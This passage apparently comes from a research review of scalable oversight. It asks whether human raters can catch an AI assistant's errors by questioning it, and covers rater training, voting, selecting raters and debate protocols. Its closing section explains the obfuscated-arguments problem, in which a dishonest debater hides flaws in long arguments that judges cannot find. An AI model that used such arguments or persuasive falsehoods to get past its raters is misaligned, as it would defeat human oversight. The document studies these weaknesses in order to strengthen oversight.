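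The overall difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance, but the supplied questions also did worse in a more sensitive, preplanned analysis, which used participants' probabilities and allowed for differences between people and between questions. Participants with the supplied questions gained slightly less confidence in the correct answer over the whole process (p = 0.010). They also gained less during the research, when the questions should have helped.

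An exploratory analysis suggests that the loss came from cases where GPT-4 was right. In those cases, participants with the supplied questions were a little more doubtful of its answer and moved towards it less than the other group did. When GPT-4 was wrong, both groups moved towards its answer by about the same amount.

Doing research made both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. They suggest that participants grew more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even one with little bearing on the conclusion. A wrong answer about surgery may contain a dozen true statements about anatomy, and a rater who checks those will be reassured.

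### Ten people without the AI's answer

Another ten people researched the same 48 questions without seeing GPT-4's answers or the supplied questions. They averaged 73%, about the same as the others, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

With 48 questions, luck alone would give scores a standard deviation of about 6 points. In this group it was 12, so some of these people were probably much better researchers than others. Among participants who saw GPT-4's answer but no supplied questions, the standard deviation was only 4 points, less than luck would produce if people had worked out each answer independently. Most of them may have usually ended up agreeing with GPT-4, which would explain the similar scores, since they all saw the same 36 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

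Seeing the answer may therefore have helped weak researchers and held back strong ones. But this group was recruited separately rather than assigned at random, and ten people are too few to support much of a conclusion.

Recchia and colleagues also tried to teach an AI the skills of the two best researchers. They trained GPT-4o on 72 of the pair's recorded searches, had it write imaginary searches of the same kind for 362 new questions, and asked it for answers. It did no better than when they asked it directly.

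### Why the supplied questions didn't help

The disadvantage in the first wave disappeared in the second, after the researchers changed the pay and the instructions. First-wave participants earned $17.50 per question, right or wrong, plus $100 if they wrote down their reasoning throughout. In the second wave, the researchers required written reasoning and added a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

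The instructions had also treated the two groups less equally than they seemed to. In the first wave, participants started their 20-minute timer before opening the question, so anyone with six extra questions to read had less time for research. In the second wave, they started it after reading everything. First-wave participants who reached a conclusion early also had to spend the remaining time checking GPT-4's claims. Second-wave participants could stop early or continue past 20 minutes, though few continued.

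Any of these changes might have removed the disadvantage. There may also have been no real disadvantage in the first place, because the second wave was small and the difference between the two waves' results could be due to chance. The supplied questions did not clearly help in either wave.

The quality of the supplied questions was probably part of the problem. For the 12 cases that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged which questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. They approved only 28 of the 72, although every case had at least one. GPT-4's priority ratings were somewhat useful, since the experts approved 22 of the 43 questions it had marked as high priority and only 6 of the other 29. The questions about surgery were the best, with 10 of 18 approved, and those about Lojban were the worst, with 4 of 18.

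Two of the six questions about the funeral sentence were weak because they asked whether GPT-4 had correctly translated phrases that appeared in both Lojban options. The answers could not help a participant choose between the options, but a participant who confirmed GPT-4's reading of those phrases might well have trusted GPT-4 more.

The two questions about the verbs were much better, but participants still had to interpret what they found. GPT-4 had translated *krixa*, the verb in the second option, as "scream". One participant's recorded search found a dictionary entry that defines it as "cries out/yells/howls". A participant expecting either "cry" or "scream" could read this entry as supporting or contradicting GPT-4. The list specified what to look up, but not which findings would count against the answer.

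Recchia and colleagues offer two further explanations. Six extra questions may have divided participants' attention, and some may have worked through them mechanically instead of following their own doubts. The topics may also have been too hard to learn in 20 minutes, whatever questions participants started with.

### Assistants that question the rater

An assistant can also respond to a claim by asking the rater about it. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, tested this with 204 people who judged whether statements on divisive social issues were logically valid. Some got no help, some read an AI system's explanation of what was right or wrong with the statement, and some got the same kind of information phrased as a question.

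Business Digest's *Don't believe everything AI tells you* gives the example of a statement that violent video games cause aggression because a player had stabbed another after losing a game. Some people were asked whether one aggressive player means that anyone who plays such games will become aggressive. People who got questions like this were significantly better at spotting flawed statements than people who got explanations or no help. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a page about the same project, adds that the questions made people more eager to check other sources.

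This is a promising result, but the AI system in the experiment was always correct. It could ask about the leap from one player to all players only because it had already identified that leap as the flaw. An assistant that has mistaken a burst artery for an inflamed pancreas hasn't identified its own error, and may ask the rater about something irrelevant or lead her to the same mistake. The participants were also judging whether a conclusion followed from its premises, and they could see both, whereas a rater who lacks a medical fact can't get it by thinking harder.

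Experts may find such questions too obvious to be useful. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, showed six spine specialists a system that predicts how well treatments for chronic back pain will work and displays questions next to its predictions. One question was whether the patient's age of 47 was relevant, and another was when and where on the spine an earlier operation was done. The specialists generally thought the questions wouldn't help them reflect, because they already considered earlier operations and didn't think age mattered much.

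The clinicians did see a use for the questions as reminders at the end of a long day, and for beginners who might otherwise accept the prediction. They also thought a good question should raise something outside the clinician's usual reasoning, and that the clinician should be able to answer it and act on the answer. These are opinions from interviews, and Fischer and colleagues did not measure whether the questions changed any decisions. When the researchers had a language model write the questions, a few of the questions referred to measurements that weren't in the patient data, such as haemoglobin levels.

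Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a guide for designers, recommends showing questions next to AI output. It also warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises testing them with the system's actual users. The second experiment by Recchia and colleagues is a good reason to heed that warning.

An assistant can also anticipate the rater's likely mistake. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary one-sided explanations with ones that contrasted the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. The contrastive explanations improved people's own decision-making skills more, without making their decisions less accurate. That makes them closer to training than most help from an assistant. But if the assistant is wrong, the same kind of explanation could lead a rater to abandon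 a correct first impression.

### Teaching police to withhold evidence

The clearest success in training questioners comes from police interviews. *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and Strömwall, 2006) reports that a short course greatly improved how well police trainees detected lies. Hartwig's doctoral thesis, *Interrogating to detect deception and truth* (2005), describes this experiment and the ones that led up to it.

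In an earlier study, 30 experienced officers questioned mock suspects however they liked and judged 56.7% of them correctly, about as well as guessing. Officers seldom find out for certain whether a suspect lied to them, which may be why they had learned so little from years of practice.

Hartwig then tested the effect of when interviewers reveal evidence. Guilty students stole money from a briefcase in a shop. Innocent students visited the same shop and had a reason to touch the briefcase, so the same evidence, a witness and some fingerprints, applied to both groups. People who watched the recordings were right just over 42% of the time when interviewers revealed the evidence at the start, and just over 60% when interviewers kept it until the end.

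*Police officers’ use of evidence to elicit admissions* explains that when suspects don't know what evidence the interviewer has, a guilty one who denies the crime will typically contradict that evidence, while an innocent one tends to volunteer the information. If the interviewer begins by mentioning fingerprints on a briefcase, for example, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for having touched it.

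For the main experiment, half of 82 police trainees took a course of about three hours. They learned to pick out the incriminating facts in a case file, let the suspect tell the whole story first, and then ask about those facts without revealing them. For instance, if a witness had seen the suspect's car near the scene, they would ask whether he owned a car, what it looked like, and where he had driven that day. They practised on each other several times. All 82 trainees then interviewed one mock suspect each.

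The rates for liars and truth-tellers in the table come from Hartwig's figures for how many suspects in each group the interviewers believed.

| | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 85.4% (35 of 41) | 56.1% (23 of 41) |
| Liars caught | 86% | 55% |
| Truth-tellers believed | 85% | 57% |

Training raised both rates, so the trained interviewers had not simply become more suspicious. They asked better questions, as shown by the liars they interviewed, who contradicted the evidence more often than liars interviewed by untrained interviewers. Truth-tellers showed no such increase. Trained interviewers also judged the answers better. They were more likely to call a suspect a liar the more the suspect contradicted the evidence, whereas untrained interviewers' verdicts showed no clear link to these contradictions.

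This is a large effect from one afternoon of teaching, though each figure is based on 41 interviews. The test also suited the training, because every case file contained the kind of evidence the course had taught trainees to use. *Scientific Interrogation* (2025) claims that the technique also works in job interviews and security screening, but the 85.4% it cites for police trainees comes from this same experiment.

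### Withholding evidence from an AI assistant

According to *Improving professional observers’ veracity judgments* (2020), the technique assumes that liars and truth-tellers think differently and that both try to control the impression they make. An assistant that is honestly mistaken fits neither assumption. It has no crime to conceal, and it won't avoid mentioning a fact because it is incriminating.

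Consultancy is closer to a police interview. An AI that has to defend a wrong answer about a story has the whole text, including the passages that count against that answer. A judge who has already confirmed one of those passages could ask an open question about that part of the story before revealing that she knows the passage. A consultant with the right answer has no reason to omit it but may still do so for lack of space, so an omission is weaker evidence of a wrong answer than a contradiction is.

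Withholding a fact can also expose an honest mistake, for a different reason. In the surgery example, the assistant recommends a scan for a man whose blood pressure is falling. The rater could reset the conversation and ask, without describing the patient, when it would be dangerous to delay an operation for a scan. If the assistant names falling blood pressure, it has contradicted its own recommendation. Because of the reset, it couldn't fit the general rule to its earlier answer.

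Resetting the conversation gives the rater an advantage over a police interviewer, who can't make a suspect forget evidence he has heard. The rater can ask the same question with and without the evidence, in either order, and compare the replies. But the assistant also loses access to its earlier statements, so the rater has to keep her own record of them.

Hartwig's teaching method may transfer to raters better than the technique itself. The trainees learned one procedure, and before the interview they planned their questions and knew which replies would count against the suspect. Raters in the two experiments by Recchia and colleagues got a list of tips or a list of questions, and had to decide for themselves what the results meant. A course for raters could drill a single routine, such as asking the assistant for the general rule in a fresh conversation, then comparing that rule with the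 case.

Raters could also practise more cheaply than police can. Ahlgren (2020), in *Effects of the Evidence Framing Matrix -Technique Training in Simulated Interrogations*, piloted training in a related technique with computer avatars as suspects. Raters can practise on a real assistant instead of a simulation, using questions whose answers the trainer knows.

Research on education offers only an indirect comparison with rater training. Fischer and colleagues mention several chatbots that use Socratic questioning with students. Because the chatbot asks the questions, a student could become very good at answering them without learning how to ask their own.

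### A trial that could settle the question

None of these experiments trained some raters to question an AI assistant and compared them with untrained raters. A trial that did so would need to assign raters at random to a course, to the supplied questions, or to a control group that practises for as long without advice or feedback. The researchers should not remove weak raters before assignment, because the trial should also test whether training helps them most.

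Training and testing should use different subjects, so that raters can't succeed by remembering facts from the course. Raters who practise on law and surgery could be tested on Lojban or chemistry. The assistants should differ as well. Some should make their own mistakes, others should defend an assigned wrong answer, and at least one should be stronger than any that raters met in training. A technique that works only because GPT-3.5 contradicts itself would then fail the test.

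The trial should count the assistant's right and wrong answers separately, which affects how large it must be. Suppose each rater questions the assistant about 48 cases and it gets 12 wrong. Suppose also that untrained raters catch 40% of the wrong answers on average, and that true catch rates vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The trial would then need about 50 raters per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 50%.

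A rise of that size adds only 2.5 points to a rater's accuracy, and a 3.3-point drop in her keep rate would cancel that gain. If untrained raters keep an average of 80% of right answers, and their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, a trial needs about 100 raters per group to detect that drop. A smaller trial could easily find that training helps raters catch errors but miss the drop that leaves them no more accurate.

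Raters should return about a month later to judge another 48 cases on new subjects, without notes or supplied questions. At seven minutes per case, the two tests would take each person about 11 hours, less time than the freelancers spent on research for Recchia and colleagues. If the advantage has disappeared by then, either raters need regular refreshers or the course only made them try harder for a day.

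The researchers could also test a smaller skill, which is recognizing whether a reply answers the question. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), participants judged whether a particular explanation of an AI decision could answer each of four questions, some of which went beyond what the explanation covered. Raters could similarly mark whether each of an assistant's replies answers the question they asked. Raters who often mistake a fluent reply for an answer will miss when they should ask again.

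Outside judges could score the raters' questions without knowing which group each conversation came from. This could show whether the course had improved the questions or only the raters' judgement.

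## Does oversight by questioning depend on a skilled few?

Until someone shows that training works, a developer could look for raters who already question well and leave the oversight to them. The argument for doing this has four premises:

1. Some raters are consistently better at questioning than others.
2. Questioning an assistant rewards that skill more than reading a static critique does.
3. Training doesn't bring weaker raters up to the level of better ones.
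4. Neither a different protocol nor pooling several raters' judgements can make up for the missing skill.

If all four are true, reliable oversight by questioning needs a selected minority of raters.

### Whether good questioners stay good

The best reason to expect lasting differences in questioning skill comes from forecasting. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which some amateurs predicted world events much better than their peers and many professionals. These "superforecasters" stayed accurate for years, whereas people who were merely lucky would have fallen back towards the average. Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train similar "superjudges" for debate.

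Tetlock had a large set of questions that events eventually answered. Raters in questioning experiments have had far fewer cases each, and nobody seems to have tested whether the raters who do better than others do so again on new subjects. Michael and colleagues' statistical model suggests that judges really differ, but it doesn't show how long the differences last.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann found a separate ability to work with an AI among 667 people, which fits the idea of a lasting skill. But how well people took the AI's perspective also varied from moment to moment, and this affected the quality of the AI's replies. Some of what looks like skill in a short test may therefore be temporary.

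### Whether questioning favours the skilled

Unlike a reader of a static critique, a rater who questions an assistant has to find the issues herself, which could plausibly widen the gap between good and bad raters. Michael and colleagues' estimates give this some support, since stronger and weaker judges differed far more in consultancy than in debates between people. However, their study compared consultancy with debate rather than with reading a critique.

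People's performance can also differ a great deal when they only read an AI's output and can't question it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with one that had a similar flavour and fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time offered suggestions with explanations. The half of participants with the higher need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, picked the right ingredient to remove 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the other half.

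Talking to an AI may even narrow such gaps. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a boss by diagnosing a business problem and proposing a solution. The more educated participants outscored the less educated by 0.548 standard deviations without help, and by 0.139 with an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Riedl and Weidmann also found that people of lower ability gained the most from AI, although those of higher ability still did best overall.

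The evidence is mixed. Cruces and colleagues cite an experiment in Kenya in which AI business advice helped entrepreneurs who were already doing well and hurt those who were doing badly.

These participants were also using AI to do a task, whereas a rater has to judge what the AI produces. Someone who writes weak emails can catch up by letting the assistant do most of the writing. In the Argentine experiment, people who used the assistant intensively did well on the main task even if they put in little effort themselves. A rater who catches up this way has simply accepted the assistant's answers, so a narrower gap between raters may mean less oversight.

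The way people and AI share the work may matter more. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, concludes that novices benefit when AI works alongside them, while experts benefit when AI and people divide the work. It describes a chatbot that filtered out uninterested customers before they reached sales agents. Low-skilled agents became slower because they were left with the harder cases. A developer who lets AI rate the easy answers and gives people the uncertain ones would be dividing the work in much the same way. Skilled raters might therefore have a larger advantage there than in experiments where everyone gets a mixture of cases.

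### Training and making people think first

Advice and supplied questions have not helped raters outperform the assistants they were checking. The results of Buçinca and colleagues also suggest that this kind of help may favour the people who need it least. In some versions of their experiment, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. The table shows how often people were right when the AI was wrong.

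| | Suggestion shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|
| Ingredient to remove, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Ingredient to remove, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Whole replacement, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
| Whole replacement, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

Every gain except the last was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that making people think first mostly benefited those who already enjoyed thinking. However, both groups gained about the same on the easier part of the task. For the whole replacement, the difference between a nine-point gain and a three-point gain could be due to chance.

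Thinking first also did not make people more accurate overall, when the questions the AI got right were included. When the AI was wrong, people who had never seen its suggestion did even better, picking the right ingredient 49% of the time.

The strongest evidence that training could work comes from outside AI. A three-hour course greatly improved police trainees' interviews, and Irving and Askell report that brief training in probability still improved people's forecasts one or two years later. Without a comparable trial of raters, the failure of a tutorial and a list of questions is weak evidence of what a good course could do.

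The premise also requires more than a developer needs. A course that raised every rater's accuracy by ten points would leave the gap between good and bad raters unchanged, but if ordinary raters became accurate enough, the developer wouldn't have to select raters for skill.

### Replacing skill with a protocol

The claim that nothing can replace skill is the weakest of the four premises because there is some evidence against it, while the others mostly lack evidence.

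Khan and colleagues' judges were just as accurate in debates when they couldn't ask questions. The more recent *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to argue about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before reading a debate to 57.6% afterwards. In consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

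Debate's advantage is less certain than these figures suggest. The debate group began below chance, so it had more room to improve. The percentages imply about 92 judges in debate and 80 in consultancy, few enough that the difference in final scores could be luck. A final accuracy of 57.6% on two-option questions is also far too low for reliable oversight.

Prescribing the questions is another way to reduce the need for clever ones. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, prove that a person can sometimes check a claim without knowing what to ask. The person runs a series of checks, some chosen at random, rejects the claim if any check fails, and accepts it once enough have passed. The AI can't prepare for the random checks because it can't predict them.

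In one example, a correctly done check exposes a false claim 80% of the time, and the reviewer does at least 97% of checks correctly. A review of two to eleven checks then accepts at most 10% of false claims and rejects at most 20% of true ones. Longer reviews reject too many true claims, because each extra check gives the reviewer another chance to make a mistake.

The method works badly when a flaw is rare. Suppose a conference schedule has to meet 20 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who picks a requirement at random each time needs 59 checks to have a 95% chance of finding the problem, when she could check all 20 instead. The proof also assumes a known limit on how often a false claim passes a check, and nobody has such a limit for a question about surgery. Zhang and colleagues expect people with more expertise to carry out the checks more reliably, so the method would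 still depend partly on skill. They have not tested it on people.

### Replacing skill with votes

Pooling judgements is simpler. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, which Irving and Askell mention, a majority vote is more accurate than the individual voters if each is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently. The vote is less accurate than the individuals if each is wrong more than half the time.

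Recchia and colleagues' first participants questioned an assistant, GPT-3.5. They kept most of its right answers but caught fewer than half of its wrong ones. If raters made mistakes independently at these rates, a majority vote would keep more of the right answers but catch fewer of the wrong ones. The table shows the results for an assistant that is right 75% of the time.

| Raters voting | Right answers kept | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy |
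|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 37.5% | 70.9% |
| 3 | 91.4% | 31.6% | 76.5% |
| 9 | 98.8% | 21.7% | 79.5% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 10.0% | 77.5% |

Voting raises accuracy above the 75% that raters would get by always accepting the assistant's answer, but mostly by overruling raters who reject right answers. Most raters accept each wrong answer, so adding raters lowers the share of wrong answers caught. With enough raters, the vote would agree with the assistant every time.

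A different voting rule avoids this. If the developer rejects an answer whenever at least three of nine raters reject it, the group catches 72% of the wrong answers and keeps 79% of the right ones. Nine mediocre questioners would together be about as discerning as one of the judges who faced human consultants in Michael and colleagues' study, by the bell-curve estimate used earlier. The group would substitute for individual skill, but each answer would need nine judgements.

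Combining raters' votes relies on the assumption that they make independent mistakes, but raters who question the same assistant about the same case will often hear the same persuasive falsehood. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, a combined vote added nine points to raters' accuracy on stories but less than three on exam questions. Carro and colleagues found that votes after a debate were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when weighted by confidence. Those are the highest final scores for a single group decision in their experiments with people, but individual judgements in the same data were right 61.3% of the time, so most of the improvement came from the debate. Letting people discuss the case after reading the debate did not improve accuracy.

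Protocols and votes can replace some skill, though no one has shown that they can replace all of it. A developer who relies on debate has also partly abandoned questioning.

### What selection would cost

A developer who wants to select skilled raters has to identify them. Irving and Askell suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges, of people who have had more time to think, or of experts. Ideally the selection method would work without an answer key, but researchers would still need known answers to test it. The raters' skill would also have to carry over to new subjects. Irving and Askell note that expertise often doesn't, but they think skill at evaluating arguments might.

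A developer might benefit from recruiting raters outside crowdwork platforms. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, found that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. It is unclear whether this reflects skill, effort or pay.

Accurate testing takes time. Suppose raters' true accuracy averages 80%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Suppose also that a developer tests candidates at seven minutes per question and hires the best tenth.

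| Test questions | Hours per candidate | Average true accuracy of those hired |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.4 | 83.5% |
| 47 | 5.5 | 85.7% |
| 256 | 30 | 87.8% |

Hiring one rater with the longest test takes about 300 hours of testing, because nine out of ten candidates fail. Even a perfect test would only select raters who are right 88.8% of the time. A vote among three unselected raters would be right 89.6% of the time if their mistakes were independent, and it requires no testing. If their mistakes overlap, the vote will do worse, and selection might be the better choice.

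The selected raters would also have a heavy workload. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training an advanced AI system would require tens of millions of short interactions with as many as tens of thousands of raters. Ten million conversations of seven minutes would take 10,000 raters about 117 hours each. If only the best 1,000 did the work, each would need 1,167 hours, or 29 weeks of full-time questioning.

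One alternative is to select judgements instead of people. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgements with a self-rated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%. But this left only 27.6% of the judgements, and the answers that nobody felt confident about may be the ones that most need checking. Confidence can also mislead, as it did with Liu and colleagues' detective stories.

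Selecting raters creates a different problem when a question is about values. Irving and Askell expect people and cultures to keep disagreeing about what is good even after careful reflection, and they warn that any filter for good judges could introduce bias. A filter based on agreement with the majority would remove people with minority views along with careless raters. Selecting for skill might also narrow the group to mostly educated raters, since the more educated participants in the Argentine experiment used the assistant somewhat more effectively.

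A skilled few might agree on an answer that the wider public would dispute. Irving and Askell want AI systems to recognise such disagreements, then either choose an action that is reasonable whichever side is right or ask people to deliberate further. But a system can't learn to recognise a disagreement that is missing from its training data.

The developer could reduce this problem by separating questioning from judging. A few skilled raters would question the assistant, and a much wider range of people would read and judge the conversations. In a study by Levine and colleagues, students judged interviews nearly as well as the federal agents who had conducted them, so this approach might preserve much of the benefit of skilled questioning. But the questioners would still choose which issues came up, and people with different values might have asked about other things.

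### Arguments that defeat good questioners

Selecting the best questioners helps only if they are good enough. Some arguments may be wrong in a way that no questioner can find.

Barnes and Christiano describe the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*, a 2020 report on debates between people. They found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument in which a few steps were wrong and neither debater knew which. The dishonest debater could do this by choosing supporting claims that sounded relevant and would probably be true if the answer were right. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could say only that there must be a mistake somewhere.

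One illustration of the problem uses RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. Two debaters argue over whether it is the product of smaller prime numbers. The honest debater uses a mathematical test to show that it is. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding the factors, which is too hard. The dishonest debater can reply that the honest argument must also contain a mistake somewhere.

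Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different. But they believe someone could build obfuscated arguments that look like honest ones for every physics question they studied, including problems about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string.

A rater who questions an assistant is in a worse position than a judge in these debates, because no opponent tells her that the conclusion is false. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time, and its argument has 200 steps. If the answer is wrong, only one step is flawed, and a rater who questions ten steps at random has a 5% chance of reaching it. If all ten steps are sound, her confidence in the answer should rise only from 75% to 76%, but she will probably feel much surer than that.

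Starting a new conversation to look for contradictions doesn't help much either. Barnes and Christiano's debaters had a similar tool, called cross-examination, which let them question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate that didn't know what had been said since. It exposed debaters who changed what they meant from one round to the next, but an obfuscated argument can be entirely consistent.

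A rater can't reject every long argument, because honest ones can be long too. In one of Barnes and Christiano's examples, the honest argument had about 30 parts with less than half of it written out. If each of 30 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is only a 74% chance that all of them are. Experts also often have good reasons for confidence that they can't turn into steps a layperson could check, such as intuition built on many similar cases.

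Researchers are still looking for a solution to obfuscated arguments, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as a problem for existing protocols in which debaters break a hard question into simpler ones. Carro and colleagues cite a newer protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) that aims to mitigate the problem. That work is theoretical and concerns debate between AI systems, so it doesn't directly help a rater questioning a single assistant.

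For now, Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it has many flaws. A skilled questioner could follow this rule by asking for a shorter argument or several independent ones, and withholding her approval if the assistant could provide neither. She would then reject some correct answers because their only justification was too long or too intuitive for her to check.
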